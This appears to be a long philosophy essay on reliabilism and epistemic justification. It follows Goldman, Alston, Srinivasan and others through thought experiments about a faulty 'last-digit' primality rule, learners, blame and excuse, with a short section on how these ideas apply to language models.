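Alston thinks no single minimum level of reliability will work. People can be justified in believing things about their early childhood or a colleague's motives, although such beliefs are wrong far more often than beliefs about objects right in front of them. He would set the standard partly by how reliable we can realistically expect each kind of process to be. This approach would exclude the last-digit rule, despite its 81% overall accuracy, because careful division gives the right answer for every small number.

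Goldman assessed whole systems of rules, which could let a bad rule go unnoticed among good ones. Someone who knew 99 sound rules of arithmetic and also used the last-digit rule might still get nearly everything right. Mattey calls this the "free rider" problem. Goldman's solution was to require every part of the system to have a high enough share of true outputs.

The second condition rules out methods that work by fluke. Roderick Chisholm objected that reliability is too easy to achieve. Suppose a man reads tea leaves one Friday at 2:17 to learn how many planets there are, and happens to be right. If his method is "read tea leaves about the planets at 2:17 on a Friday", and he uses it only once, it is right every time. As Mattey reports, Goldman answers that nobody has a method with such details in mind, so the man's method is just reading tea leaves. Even if someone had the detailed method,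 they couldn't have acquired it in a suitable way, so its answer wouldn't be strongly justified.

This condition doesn't lead to an endless series of earlier methods, because people acquire their first methods through built-in processes. But it requires a way to measure how well a process produces methods. Rabinowitz (2005), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, notes that Goldman listed several possible measures and didn't choose between them.

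### Four learners

Four hypothetical learners are each 95% confident in their rules. Ruth and Ivan have a teacher who tests every rule on several numbers and drops it if any answer is wrong. Mei and Carl have a teacher who repeats whatever is in an old textbook without testing it. Ruth and Mei learned trial division, while Ivan and Carl learned the last-digit rule.

Ruth's answers are strongly justified, as long as nothing makes her doubt the method. Carl's aren't, because his rule is unreliable and his teacher would have taught him any rule at all.

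Ivan's teacher tested the rule on four numbers up to 100 that it classifies as prime, and by bad luck all four were prime. With numbers chosen at random, this would happen about 10% of the time with four numbers and about once in 740 tries with ten. Ivan's answers fail the first condition, since careful teaching doesn't make a bad rule reliable. This is the hardest of the four results to accept, because Ivan may well be justified in believing that the rule is correct. Testing is a good way to find out, and people are normally justified in what they validly infer from justified beliefs. Goldman can reply that he introduced strong justification to explain what knowledge requires, and that Ivan's "prime" verdicts are wrong too often for even a true one to be knowledge.

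Mei's answers fail only the second condition, if they fail at all. Whether they do depends on how reliable her way of acquiring methods was, and this can depend on more than a teacher's care. Suppose sound rules always pass Ruth's teacher's four-number test, and rules as bad as the last-digit rule pass 10% of the time. If half the rules people propose are sound, about 91% of the rules that pass will be sound. If only one in ten is sound, the figure falls to about 53%, even though the teacher tests just as carefully.

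Hatfield (1986), in *Cognition and Epistemic Reliability*, objects more generally that theories of learning set no limits on whether what people learn is true. He compares a learner to a general-purpose machine that can run a wide range of programs, supplied by the person's culture. He therefore doubts that psychologists could, as Goldman hoped, measure the reliability of the processes by which people acquire methods.

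If Hatfield is right, the second condition conflicts with Goldman's somewhat hesitant choice in 1979 to count only events inside a person's nervous system as parts of a belief-forming process. All four learners did the same thing in their heads when they listened to a teacher and believed what they heard. The difference between the two teachers lies outside the learners, so it matters only if the acquisition process includes the teacher, and perhaps the tradition behind the teacher. Centuries of users may have corrected the mistakes in Mei's old textbook, in which case repeating it could be a reliable way to teach even though her teacher checked nothing. Reliabilists face a general difficulty in deciding how broadly to describe a process, known as the generality problem.

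### A good method learned by luck

Suppose, though, that nobody has ever corrected the textbook. Most of its rules are worthless, so Mei was lucky to learn trial division, which works for every number. But when she uses it to say that 97 is prime, her answer isn't lucky in the way that Carl's is, since she would have said "not prime" if the number had been 87.

Goldman doesn't think luck always prevents justification. Whether we live in a world where perception works is arguably a matter of luck, and he accepts that people can be strongly justified partly because they are lucky. According to Mattey, Goldman compares two reckless truck drivers, only one of whom hits a child. We hold that driver more accountable, although the difference between them was luck. If luck in one's surroundings is acceptable, Goldman needs a reason to treat luck in one's education differently.

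The Humperdink example may not support the second condition. Suppose Fraud had by chance taught him a valid rule, and he applied it without seeing why it worked. Many people would still hesitate to call his belief justified, but that may be because he had no reason to trust Fraud, while Mei had the usual reasons to trust her teacher. The tea-leaf example supports the condition better, because the man's method there is right only once, by accident, whereas trial division isn't right by accident, whoever teaches it.

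*Riggs on strong justification* discusses the opposite objection. Riggs argues that if justification has to make a belief likely to be true, it can't also depend on whether the person believed responsibly. Ruth and Mei illustrate the problem. They may have listened with equal care and asked the same questions, so if Mei's answers are less justified, it isn't because of anything she did.

The second condition is most plausible for someone who has just started using a method. Mei began relying on hers by chance, but if she later multiplies the factors she finds to check that they give the original number, and would stop trusting the method if they didn't, then her reliance on it has a good cause. This fits Goldman's 1979 view that the causes sustaining a belief matter as well as those that started it. Years of praise for quick and confident answers would make her surer of the method without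 giving her reliance on it a good cause.

### Where confidence enters

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman considered giving confidence a positive role and decided against it. He imagined a man named Jones, whose parents tell him that he had amnesia when he was seven and later developed false memories of that time. The story is untrue and his memory is fine, but he has excellent reason to trust his parents. He keeps believing his memories anyway. Goldman thinks that these beliefs aren't justified, even though a reliable process produced them.

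Requiring people to believe that their processes are reliable wouldn't give this result, because Jones does believe that his are. Goldman also rejected requiring that a reliable process produce this second belief, because animals and young children don't have beliefs about where their beliefs come from and so would have no justified beliefs. He instead proposed that a belief isn't justified if using another reliable process available to the person would have led them to give it up. Such processes mainly involve recalling evidence the person already has and working out what follows from it, since he didn't think people must always look for more.

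The third condition on methods is negative in the same way. Mattey says the person should neither think that the method is unreliable nor be justified in thinking so. Training that raises Ruth's confidence in trial division from 60% to 95% therefore adds nothing to the justification of her answers. A child who divides correctly and has never wondered whether the method works meets this condition as well as Ruth does.

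Great confidence may stop a person from thinking that a method is unreliable, but they may still have good reason to think so. If a respected mathematician told Ruth that trial division often fails, and she was too sure of herself to listen, she would be in the same position as Jones. Srinivasan points out that on Goldman's view, as on Michael Bergmann's, even unjustified doubts about one's own beliefs can destroy their justification, including doubts that come from baseless paranoia. So Ruth could lose her justification by losing confidence for no good reason, even though groundless confidence wouldn't justify her belief in the first place. Training can still help her indirectly by protecting her from such doubts.

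Some externalists reject the third condition entirely. In one of Srinivasan's examples, Mary sees a red sculpture in a gallery. An assistant tells her, falsely, that a hidden red light would make anything there look red, and she ignores him. Most philosophers think her belief that the sculpture is red is no longer justified. Srinivasan compares her with Charles, a working-class man at an Oxford college who can reliably tell when people treat him in a classist way. The head of the college, whose judgment he trusts, tells him he is being oversensitive. Charles still believes the college is classist, and Srinivasan thinks he is justified and even knows it. She argues that the two cases are alike, so either both beliefs are justified or neither is.

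If she is right about Charles, being hard to persuade can help a person keep a justified belief. But it helps Charles only because his sensitivity is reliable. The same firmness would keep Carl using the last-digit rule after someone had shown him that 91 is 7 times 13.

### Norman and Nour

The best-known objection to reliabilism is that reliability isn't enough to justify a belief when the believer is unaware of it. In 1980, Laurence BonJour gave the example of Norman, a clairvoyant whose power is completely reliable in the conditions he is usually in. Norman has no evidence for or against having this power. One day it leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour thinks people have a duty to reflect critically on their beliefs and not to believe things that, as far as they know, they have no reliable way of finding out. He concludes that Norman's belief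 is unjustified because, from Norman's own point of view, it is an "unfounded hunch".

Principle 6A seems to make Norman's belief justified. In his 1986 book, Goldman answered that Norman has evidence that he isn't clairvoyant. If he were, he would probably have noticed signs of it by now, such as earlier hunches that turned out to be right. Since he hasn't, he should conclude that he has no such power, and this undermines his belief. The reply is plausible for an adult who has had plenty of chances to check, but it doesn't work if Norman's power began this morning, since he would have had no time to notice any signs.

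Srinivasan replies to BonJour with a different example. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at a friend's house. The friend's father is friendly and generous, but she leaves with a strong feeling that he is racist. She can't point to anything he did, and says she "just knows". In fact he is racist, and she has unconsciously picked up on subtle differences in how he treated her. Srinivasan thinks Nour's belief is clearly justified, and she would lose knowledge if she gave it up. But Nour knows no more about how her sensitivity works, or whether it works, than Norman knows about his clairvoyance. So if Norman's ignorance makes his belief unjustified, hers should too.

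An internalist might suspect that we are reluctant to call a victim of racism unjustified for political reasons. To test this, Srinivasan, who thinks abortion is permissible, describes a case that goes against her own politics. In it, abortion really is wrong, and a young man called Thomas can reliably sense this although everyone around him denies it. She judges that his belief would be justified. The test is useful, but its result is one philosopher's reaction, and she admits that the verdict grates on her somewhat.

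Norman and Nour may also differ in a way that has nothing to do with politics. People often pick up on hostility without knowing how, and Nour has probably learned this from experience, while Norman has no such background. Srinivasan's description doesn't include this evidence. If we imagine that Nour has never had such a feeling before or heard of anyone else having one, her belief looks more like Norman's, and the judgment that she is justified becomes less secure.

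How Nour acquired her sensitivity could also matter. She may have developed it over years of meeting people and later finding out which of them were prejudiced. Her sensitivity would then have the kind of history Goldman requires of a learned method, and a reliabilist could prefer her belief to Norman's even if she knew nothing about that history. Srinivasan's example still counts strongly against BonJour's claim that people must be able to see for themselves that their beliefs are well founded. It gives less support to the claim that reliability is enough, whatever its source.

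### When wishful thinking is reliable

Goldman raised another difficulty himself in *What Is Justified Belief?*. Suppose a benevolent demon arranges the world so that beliefs people form by wishful thinking usually come true. Wishful thinking is then a reliable process, but most of us wouldn't want to say that the resulting beliefs are justified. (If people noticed the pattern and reasoned from it, their beliefs would be justified in the ordinary way, so the example concerns people who merely wish.)

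Goldman wasn't sure how to respond. He could accept that these beliefs are justified, or he could count only how a process performs when nobody is manipulating the environment. The second option would also deal with the learner whose schoolbooks contain only examples that fit the last-digit rule. Alston similarly argues against judging reliability by an actual track record, because an unreliable instrument used only once might happen to give the right reading. He thinks a process is reliable if it would produce enough true beliefs over a long and varied series of cases. The last-digit rule wouldn't do this, even if the schoolbooks leave out the examples where it fails.

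Goldman also suggested judging every process by its reliability in the actual world. But he imagined that the actual world contains a demon who has been lazy until now and is about to start granting wishes. Wishful thinking would turn out to be reliable here too. This led him to say that our *beliefs* about which processes are reliable explain our judgments. We call wishful thinking unjustified because we think it leads to error, whatever its long-run record turns out to be.

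This suggestion makes confidence relevant again, but only the confidence of the people making the judgment. In a community where everyone trusts the last-digit rule, people would call its answers justified, and Goldman's suggestion would explain why, but it wouldn't follow that they were right. By 1986 he was measuring reliability in "normal worlds", meaning possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. Even this wouldn't make the last-digit rule reliable, since 91 is 7 times 13 in every possible world. He gave up normal worlds in 1988, partly because a world could contain a natural form of clairvoyance that doesn't fit our general beliefs, and people who used it there would seem to be justified. According to Mattey, he then judged reliability in the believer's own world and in worlds close to it.

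### Proper function and intellectual virtue

Other philosophers agree that justification or knowledge requires a connection with the truth but think that reliability alone is not enough. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), Alvin Plantinga argues that a belief has warrant only if it is produced by properly working faculties, in an environment that suits them, according to a design that successfully aims at truth. The design could come from God or from evolution. On this account, a man whose reliable power results from a brain injury, as in examples like BonJour's, has no warrant for the beliefs it produces, because the injury is a malfunction even if it happens to help.

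A learned habit can meet these requirements, because human faculties are designed for learning from other people. A child who believes a teacher is usually functioning properly. But Plantinga also held that people gain warrant from testimony only if the speaker's belief was warranted. Carl can therefore be functioning properly and still have no warrant for the last-digit rule, because the fault lies earlier in the tradition.

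Bergmann's *Justification Without Awareness* (2006) applies proper function to justification. A person's faculties must be reliable in the environment they were designed for, which may not be the one the person is in now. A demon's victim can therefore have justified beliefs, provided that the victim doesn't believe they are defeated. The account also seems to count more of a badly taught child's beliefs as justified than Goldman's does. The child can be justified in believing a false rule, and perhaps the answers that follow from it, if the child's trust in adults is working as it should and trusting adults is reliable in normal conditions. Rabinowitz proposes adding a proper-function requirement to Goldman's theory, and argues that Goldman's own conditions on how people choose and use methods already suggest one.

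Ernest Sosa and John Greco start from the person's abilities. Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can hit the target, show skill, and hit the target *because* of that skill. He calls a belief apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. Mei's answers are apt whenever she divides correctly, because her competence explains why they are true, and it doesn't matter that she was lucky to acquire it. Carl's answer of "prime" for 97 is true, but not because of any competence at recognising primes. Sosa also thinks Mei would have a better kind of knowledge if she understood why her method was reliable.

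Greco requires that the ability be a stable part of the person's intellectual character and work with their other abilities. This gives repetition a role it doesn't have in Goldman's theory. If a device implanted overnight made someone answer correctly about primes, the answers wouldn't yet reflect that person's own abilities. Years of practice could make trial division part of how someone thinks, and they could then check its results against multiplication and correct mistakes. The same practice could make the last-digit rule just as habitual, but it wouldn't be an ability, because an ability has to lead to the truth often enough.

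These accounts disagree most clearly about a method with no past. In one thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of Ruth, which immediately starts dividing 97 by 2, 3, 5 and 7. The copy is not a product of design or evolution, so on Plantinga's account its faculties have no proper function. It never acquired its method, so it can't meet Goldman's second condition. On Sosa's account it may already be competent, since it can do everything Ruth can. Many people would say that the copy has as good a reason as Ruth to believe that 97 is prime. This suggests that a method's history matters mainly as a sign of whether the person now has a method that works and would notice if it stopped working.

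## The view that upbringing excuses a belief without justifying it

Carl learned the last-digit rule from a teacher who was repeating an old textbook. By Goldman's conditions for strong justification, he is no better justified than someone who makes up answers. That seems to leave something out, since Carl did what any sensible pupil would have done. In *Strong and Weak Justification* (1988), Goldman gave people like Carl a weaker kind of justification that requires only that they be blameless.

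His example, as Mattey describes it, is a man whose culture knows nothing about probability, statistics or experiments. People there predict the future by methods such as astrology, and he makes a prediction in the approved way. We are inclined to say that his belief isn't justified, because astrology is a bad method. Even if the prediction comes true, he didn't know that it would. No accident like the misprint or the broken clock explains why he didn't know, so the obvious explanation is that he lacked justification.

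Yet we are also inclined to say that his belief is justified. He has no scientific training, everyone in his culture vouches for the method, and he couldn't find its flaws if he tried. Goldman thought we call the belief justified because we can't blame the man for holding it. He concluded that both reactions are right, because "justified" has two meanings. The man's belief is weakly justified but not strongly justified.

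### Four conditions

Goldman proposed four conditions that are together enough for weak justification:

1. The method that produced the belief is unreliable.
2. The person doesn't believe that it is unreliable.
3. The person has no reliable way of telling that it is unreliable.
4. No process that the person believes to be reliable would, if they used it, lead them to believe that the method is unreliable.

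Someone who properly uses a good method is also blameless, but Goldman included the first condition because he wanted a term for people who are blameless despite using a bad one. The third condition concerns checks that actually work, whereas the fourth concerns any check the person trusts. Suppose the astrologer's village has an oracle that would condemn astrology if asked. Its answers are random, so consulting it isn't a reliable check. But if the man trusts the oracle and has never asked it, he fails the fourth condition, because he has neglected a check he accepts.

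Without the oracle, the astrologer seems to meet all four conditions. Only the third is in doubt, because he could apparently have counted how many predictions came true. Goldman answered that the astrological establishment might explain away every failure, using further methods that the astrologer cannot show to be faulty.

The last-digit learner meets the first two conditions, because the rule is unreliable and her 95% confidence keeps her from thinking so. But a learner who can multiply fails the other two, because multiplication is reliable, she trusts it, and it would expose the rule's errors. Multiplying small numbers together would reveal 16 of the rule's 17 false "prime" verdicts up to 100, and the definition of a prime rules out the last, which is 1. So an ordinary last-digit learner isn't even weakly justified, however sincere she is. Unlike the astrologer, whose errors other people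 hide from him, she could find the errors herself.

The result changes if her teachers also trained her to treat every apparent counterexample as a slip in her own arithmetic. She then meets the fourth condition, because she no longer trusts multiplication when it conflicts with the rule. Whether she meets the third depends on what counts as having a way of telling. She can still multiply as accurately as before, but she wouldn't believe a result that conflicted with the rule. If a check she wouldn't believe doesn't count, she is weakly justified because her training disabled the check.

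In Goldman's account, trained confidence can therefore help a person meet the second and fourth conditions, which depend on what the person believes. The more thorough the indoctrination, the more securely the person meets them. This makes better sense as a way to gain an excuse than as a way to gain a reason for thinking that 91 is prime, since we do go easier on people who were more thoroughly deceived.

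### What "available" means

One objection to the third condition is that a reliable way of exposing a bad method is always available, even in a backward culture, because anyone could in principle invent statistics. Goldman replied that "available" is vague, and he compared it with having evidence. On the strictest view, people have only the evidence they are consciously thinking about. On the most generous view, they have everything stored in memory, and on views in between, they have whatever they can easily recall. Availability is broader still, because it includes what a person could learn from the people around them, some of which is much harder to get than the rest.

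For the last-digit learner, the relevant fact might be a product she is thinking of now, one she last recited ten years ago, something a classmate could tell her, or a page in a library three days' journey away. We expect her to use the product she is thinking of and hardly expect her to travel to the library. There is no exact point between these cases where a fact stops being available, and Goldman accepted that this makes weak justification vague. He still thought that, on any normal understanding of "available", nothing available to the astrologer would have shown him that astrology was unreliable.

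### The demon's victim

Goldman used the same distinction to answer the argument that a deceiving demon's victim is as justified as an ordinary person. The victim's belief-forming processes are unreliable in the world he inhabits, but he doesn't believe they are, he has no reliable way of finding out, and no method he trusts would lead him to think so. His beliefs are therefore weakly justified, which explains why we want to defend him, but they aren't strongly justified, so the case doesn't refute reliabilism.

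Mattey describes an objection to this, in which a method takes the victim's beliefs as premises and always yields the conclusion "My perceptual processes are unreliable." That conclusion is true, so the method is never wrong, and the victim would seem to have a reliable way of discovering the deception. Goldman doubted that a procedure with only one possible output counts as a method. He also said that it wasn't available to the victim, who has no natural way of arriving at it by applying the processes he already uses to his existing beliefs and experiences. This test of availability is more definite than the comparison with evidence. By this test, multiplication is available to the ordinary last-digit learner, but statistics isn't available to the astrologer.

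Goldman's answer works less well for Cohen's second victim, who relies on guesswork and wishful thinking. If this victim could compare his guesses with his later experiences, he would have a way to discover that they often fail, and he wouldn't be weakly justified. But suppose he grew up guessing, trusts nothing else and can't reason in any other way. He then seems as blameless as the careful victim, and he meets the four conditions equally well. The careful victim still seems better justified, and blamelessness can't explain the difference because both men are blameless. As Mattey points out, Goldman's account of weak justification is purely negative, and an internalist would want to add something positive, such as good reasoning from experience.

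### Alston's case against blamelessness

Three years before Goldman's paper, Alston's *Concepts of Epistemic Justification* (1985) examined the idea that justification is freedom from blame. The idea comes naturally from how we talk about conduct. Taxi fares on a business trip are justified if they break no expense rule, and a belief might likewise be justified if holding it breaks no intellectual duty. The main duty would be to do what one can to believe truths and avoid falsehoods, over a large body of beliefs.

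Alston noticed that a person can fulfil a duty in several senses. A host who ought to make a guest feel welcome might succeed, do what he believes will succeed, or do what is likely to succeed given his information. The last sense best matches when we blame people. If the host had good reason to think his efforts would work, we don't blame him when the guest feels uncomfortable. So on the blame-based view, a belief is justified when the person is justified in thinking they have adequate evidence for it, even if the evidence is poor.

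Alston's first objection was that duties require control. Someone who sees a car coming down the street can't decide not to believe it is there. He later compared belief to blood pressure, which people can influence over months, though nobody could sensibly require them to have a particular blood pressure at a given moment. A defender can fall back on duties people can carry out, such as checking facts and becoming more critical. A belief would then be unjustified if the person neglected such duties and, roughly, wouldn't have held the belief had they fulfilled them.

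Alston's counterexamples to this revised view are people who neglected nothing. Mattey's *Justification* describes one who is isolated in a culture that doesn't encourage good habits of thought. He couldn't reasonably do anything to change what he believes, so he is blameless, but Alston denied that this makes his belief justified. Another is a student who reads Locke's claim that our knowledge is limited to our own ideas, and takes it to mean that everything is a matter of opinion. The student can't follow abstract reasoning, and no reasonable amount of effort would help. We don't blame him, yet we would hardly call his interpretation justified.

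The student's case is the more persuasive of the two. A defender of the isolated believer can say that he has some support for his belief, because it rests on testimony from people he has reason to trust. The student has Locke's text in front of him and has misread it. His case shows that inability can remove blame without supporting a belief, so we can't infer that the isolated believer is justified merely because he is blameless. We would have to show that his culture's testimony gives him adequate grounds. Alston concluded that a justified belief is one based on grounds that actually indicate its truth, and that calling a belief justified is like calling a body healthy, a favorable judgment that has nothing to do with duty.

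*Epistemic Justification as a Normative Concept* (Booth, 2005) defends the blame-based view against Alston's objections, including the one about control. *The deontological conception of epistemic justification* (Nottelmann, 2013) revises Alston's description of the view but still concludes that there are strong reasons to reject it.

### Radha

Srinivasan describes a woman, Radha, who has thought hard about her belief, unlike the astrologer and the student. Radha lives in rural India with a husband who regularly beats her. He says he regrets it, but that she brought it on herself by not being obedient or caring enough. Her parents, elders and friends all agree, and nobody she knows has ever said otherwise. Radha herself has concluded that, given the natural roles of men and women, women deserve to be beaten when they misbehave.

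Srinivasan thinks that Radha's belief is obviously excused and not justified. Radha is doing the best she can, and we would be naive to expect better of ourselves in her place. To show that the belief isn't justified, Srinivasan argues that if it were, only its falsity would keep it from being knowledge, and we would have to say that Radha would know it if it were true. That seems wrong, because the belief comes from an ideology that would have produced it whether or not it was true.

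According to Srinivasan, Radha's case parallels that of the brain in a vat. The brain believes that it has hands, and Radha believes that she deserves to be beaten. Both beliefs fit how things seem to the believer, neither believer has ignored any evidence, and both are victims of a systematic illusion. If the brain's belief is justified because the brain has done nothing wrong, then so is Radha's. An internalist must either find a relevant difference between the two cases or explain why our reaction to Radha's is mistaken.

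### Is she like the brain in a vat?

Radha's belief, unlike the brain's, is about morality. Some philosophers hold that people can discover moral truths just by thinking, as they can with arithmetic. An internalist who agrees can say that proper reflection would have shown Radha her mistake, whereas no amount of reflection would show the brain that it has no hands. Srinivasan replies that this contradicts the example, in which Radha has reflected as thoroughly as she can. The disagreement is over what "proper" means. Radha has already reflected properly if that means thinking as well as she is able to. If it means thinking correctly, the internalist has adopted a standard that some careful people can't meet, which was what internalists disliked about reliabilism.

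Johnson King (2020), in *Radical Internalism*, draws a different contrast between the brain and Radha. We sympathise with the brain because an ordinary person could have exactly the same experiences and be right, and neither could tell which one they were. Radha has no counterpart who is right. Whether someone deserves to be beaten depends on the facts of their situation, and since Radha doesn't deserve it, nobody in a situation just like hers does either.

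An example from arithmetic suggests that this contrast can't matter much. If a demon tricks a careful learner into believing that 91 is prime, the learner has no counterpart who is right about it, yet many people would still call the belief justified.

Schwarz (2022), in *Srinivasan's "radical externalism"*, instead compares the brain's evidence with Radha's. It looks and feels to the brain as if it has hands, and a perceptual appearance is some evidence that things are as they appear. Radha has no such appearance. She has heard people defend a view, but Schwarz rejects any general principle that hearing a view defended is evidence for it.

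Schwarz is right about the general principle, since people defend all sorts of views. But Radha has heard one view, without dissent, from everyone she has reason to trust, and children normally get good evidence for most of what they know this way. If this gave Radha no evidence, then Mei's teacher gave Mei no reason to believe in trial division. Schwarz could say that testimony supports moral beliefs less than factual ones, or that Radha has reason to distrust people who benefit from what they tell her. Either answer would need further argument, and the second wouldn't apply to her friends.

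Schwarz also shares Srinivasan's reactions to her examples but questions what the examples could prove. Critics of externalism never claimed that it goes wrong in every case, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute an analysis of a concept. So a correct verdict about Radha doesn't help externalism if its verdict about the brain is still wrong. Srinivasan's argument works only if the two cases are alike in every respect that matters to justification, and Schwarz takes the difference in our reactions as some evidence that they aren't.

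Srinivasan would trust the reaction to Radha over the reaction to the brain, because the world contains many people like Radha and, as far as she knows, no brains in vats. She also cites research by Jennifer Nagel and colleagues, who found that people who scored higher on empathy were more willing to call the characters in such sceptical stories justified. This fits Goldman's suggestion that we call blameless people's beliefs justified partly because we are reluctant to condemn them. But the finding doesn't show that empathetic people are wrong, since they may be better at seeing the situation from the character's side.

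### Credit for trying

Johnson King doesn't think internalists need to avoid the comparison. Internalism leaves open how justified Radha and the brain are. On Johnson King's own version, justification comes in degrees, and people earn it by doing intellectual work, such as checking their evidence for gaps and distortions. She says that if Radha repeatedly examines her belief and always returns to it, the belief is "fairly well-justified".

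She defends this verdict partly on grounds of respect. Radha has assembled arguments that support one another and has tested them as well as she could. Calling her belief unjustified because of where it came from treats her as a helpless dupe, when she has been thinking for herself. Calling the belief justified doesn't endorse the ideology behind it, just as calling the brain justified doesn't endorse putting brains in vats. The distinction is also useful in practice, because we need different ways of reaching people who hold pernicious beliefs because they never bothered to check and people who hold them because all their evidence is bad.

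On this view, being sure of a belief does nothing to justify it. Johnson King imagines Alice, a white woman who feels that her colleague Liam, a black man, speaks to her in a dismissive and sexist way. Liam answers that people, and white women in particular, often see aggression in him because of racial stereotypes, and he reminds her of times he went out of his way to be gracious. Alice dismisses all this because she is sure that things must be as they seem to her. Johnson King judges that Alice's belief isn't very well justified, even if Alice is reliable and Liam is wrong. She applies the same reasoning to Charles, whom Srinivasan counts as justified in ignoring the head of his college. In her view, he was justified to some extent if he had some grasp of why his own judgment was better, but not if he was merely sure of himself.

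She admits the account has uncomfortable results. If oppression has damaged Radha's confidence so badly that she never reflects, her belief is less justified than it would be if she did, which seems harsh. And a privileged person with thoroughly misleading evidence could be fairly well justified in thinking he is a victim.

The harder problem is whether a person's work helps justify her belief when her training has left her with a faulty way of checking it. Suppose the last-digit learner spends every weekend testing the rule against a table of primes that her teachers compiled by using the rule. She deserves credit for her diligence. But she learns no more on the hundredth weekend than on the first, so it is hard to see how the extra work could add to her justification for believing that 91 is prime. Johnson King says that the quality of a person's evidence matters as well as their effort.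 The learner's evidence here is nearly worthless, though she can't see that, and her diligence seems to reflect well on her without justifying her belief.

### Different concepts for different purposes

Alston (1993), in *Epistemic Desiderata*, came to think that there is no single thing called justification, only various ways in which beliefs can be better or worse. Pettigrew (2021), in *Radical epistemology, structural explanations, and epistemic weaponry*, develops this idea in reply to Srinivasan. He compares the dispute to one about whether a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails when we know it is biased but don't know which way. We should be equally confident in heads and tails, but the coin itself favors one side. Both sides of the dispute can be right, because "likely" expresses two useful concepts.

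His examples show what each concept of justification might be for. In the first, Jeremy pours Isaak a drink from what he has every reason to think is his bottle of gin. Someone else has left paint stripper there in an identical bottle, and Isaak falls severely ill. To decide whether to blame Jeremy, we ask whether his belief was justified given what he could tell. In the second example, which comes from Clayton Littlejohn, Harry aims a revolver at a man he takes to be Bobby, an enemy who intends to hurt him. A bystander who forcibly stops Harry wrongs him if the man is Bobby, but not if the man is Bobby's harmless identical twin. Everything looks the same to Harry in both cases, so a concept of justification that determines when others may interfere has to depend on facts he can't detect.

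Pettigrew also thinks that the internalist concept helps us protect people from manipulation. Gaslighting leads people to doubt their own sound judgment. It works on those who respond reasonably to the evidence they are given, so its victims need better information. Other tricks work only on people who reason badly, and those people need to reason better. For example, suppose police test the DNA of all 100,000 residents of a town with a test that is wrong 1% of the time, and charge the first person who matches. About 1,000 innocent residents would match, so the defendant's chance of being guilty is about 1 in 1,000, but a prosecutor can expect jurors to put it at 99%.

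The same is true of bad upbringings. A last-digit learner who has seen 3 times 3 and ignored it needs better habits, while one who has only seen corrupted tables needs new tables. But the difference doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to rely on their answers, because the rule is wrong equally often in both cases.

### "Weakly justified" or "merely excused"

Pettigrew argues that "excusable" and "justified" aren't interchangeable, even if both labels apply to blameless people with bad methods. He gives two examples of beliefs that are excusable but that most internalists wouldn't call justified. One is a belief that someone implants in your brain without your noticing. The other is a small mistake that you make because you have to calculate something in a hurry.

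Goldman's weak justification amounts to an excuse. His conditions require only that the person neither believes nor could find out that something is wrong, and he applied parallel conditions to built-in processes. Someone with an undetectable implant could meet them all without having any reason for the belief. An internalist who wants to say more for Carl has to point to something he has that the person with the implant lacks, such as a teacher who seemed competent.

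This affects what Carl may do with the belief. A justified belief can support others, so if trusting his teacher gave Carl a reason to accept the rule, he also has some reason to think that 91 is prime and can sensibly bet on it. An excuse doesn't support further beliefs. The man with the implant may be blameless for each new conclusion, but he has no more reason for the last than he had for the first. Whether Carl's belief is justified or only excused, he doesn't know that 91 is prime, and his confidence gives nobody else a reason to believe it.

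### Blame for a system that can't choose its training

No language model can have chosen the training that produced it, just as no person chooses their early upbringing. But people can later take steps to change their habits, and the duties that Alston considered on behalf of the blame-based view are duties to take such steps. If a language model can't take responsibility for its habits in this way, it makes no sense to blame it for a wrong answer, or to excuse it, since an excuse is a reply to possible blame.

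Critics of externalism complain that it treats believers like thermometers. Srinivasan answers, with Aristotle in mind, that whether something is a good thermometer is already a question about how things ought to be. Alston similarly replaces Goldman's talk of permitted beliefs with talk of beliefs that deserve a positive evaluation. Johnson King repeats the internalist complaint that such standards don't guide believers, but the complaint matters less when other people do the evaluating and can change the system.

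Without mentioning blame, we can still use two of Goldman's conditions to ask whether a model's method is unreliable and whether the model had a reliable way to detect this. A model that can run a division program but answers from the last digit has a check it didn't use, so its developers should train it to use the check. A model that can neither run such a program nor divide needs one of those abilities. The developers, rather than the model, need an excuse if they rewarded the last-digit rule because they never tested it on 91.

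## Methods that cannot be checked without being used

A last-digit learner can check her rule by multiplying 7 by 13, because multiplication doesn't depend on the rule. Memory as a whole doesn't seem to allow an independent check like this. To find out how often she remembers correctly, she would have to compare her memories with what happened, and then remember the results long enough to count them. Perception and basic reasoning raise the same difficulty. If people are justified in relying on these methods, their justification can't come from an independent test.

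Many philosophers conclude that people have an entitlement to such methods, meaning a right to rely on them without first having evidence that they work. A thoroughly trained learner might then claim the same right for the last-digit rule, but whether she has it depends on where the right comes from.

### Why the checks go round in a circle

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, describes someone who sees a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A second person can check this by looking, studying a photograph or reading an instrument, but every check eventually relies on someone's senses. Indirect arguments have the same problem. Perception seems reliable because it helps us predict events and because observers usually agree, but we find out that a prediction came true by looking, and that others agree by listening to them. Alston calls a source of belief basic if any otherwise good argument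 for its reliability would have to use premises drawn from that source. He thinks perception, memory, introspection, induction and deduction are plausibly basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that if we trust it because it has worked so far, we are using induction to support induction.

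For deduction, *Knowledge of Logic* (Boghossian 2001) considers modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer q from p and "if p, then q". One might defend the rule by arguing that, given the meaning of "if", q is true if p and "if p, then q" are both true. Suppose that both are true. Concluding that q is true then requires modus ponens. Philosophers call such an argument rule-circular because it uses the rule it defends.

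W. V. Quine hoped to support logic by experience, keeping whichever logic belongs to the theory that best fits our observations. Boghossian replies that we need logic to compare the theories. For example, we would have to reason that the best theory is the one with a certain feature, that a particular theory has that feature, and that it is therefore the best.

If we refused to accept any argument of this kind, then according to Boghossian nobody could be justified in believing that modus ponens works, and so nobody could be entitled to use it. Every conclusion reached by deduction would lose its support, including the conclusion that logic can't be justified. This makes the sceptic's position unstable, but it doesn't show what justifies our own position.

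### Alston on perception and established practice

A person who wants to show that perception is reliable could list many perceptual beliefs, check whether each was true, and find that 97% were. The list doesn't include the claim that perception is reliable. The argument is circular only because the person relied on perception to compile the list, and Alston calls this epistemic circularity.

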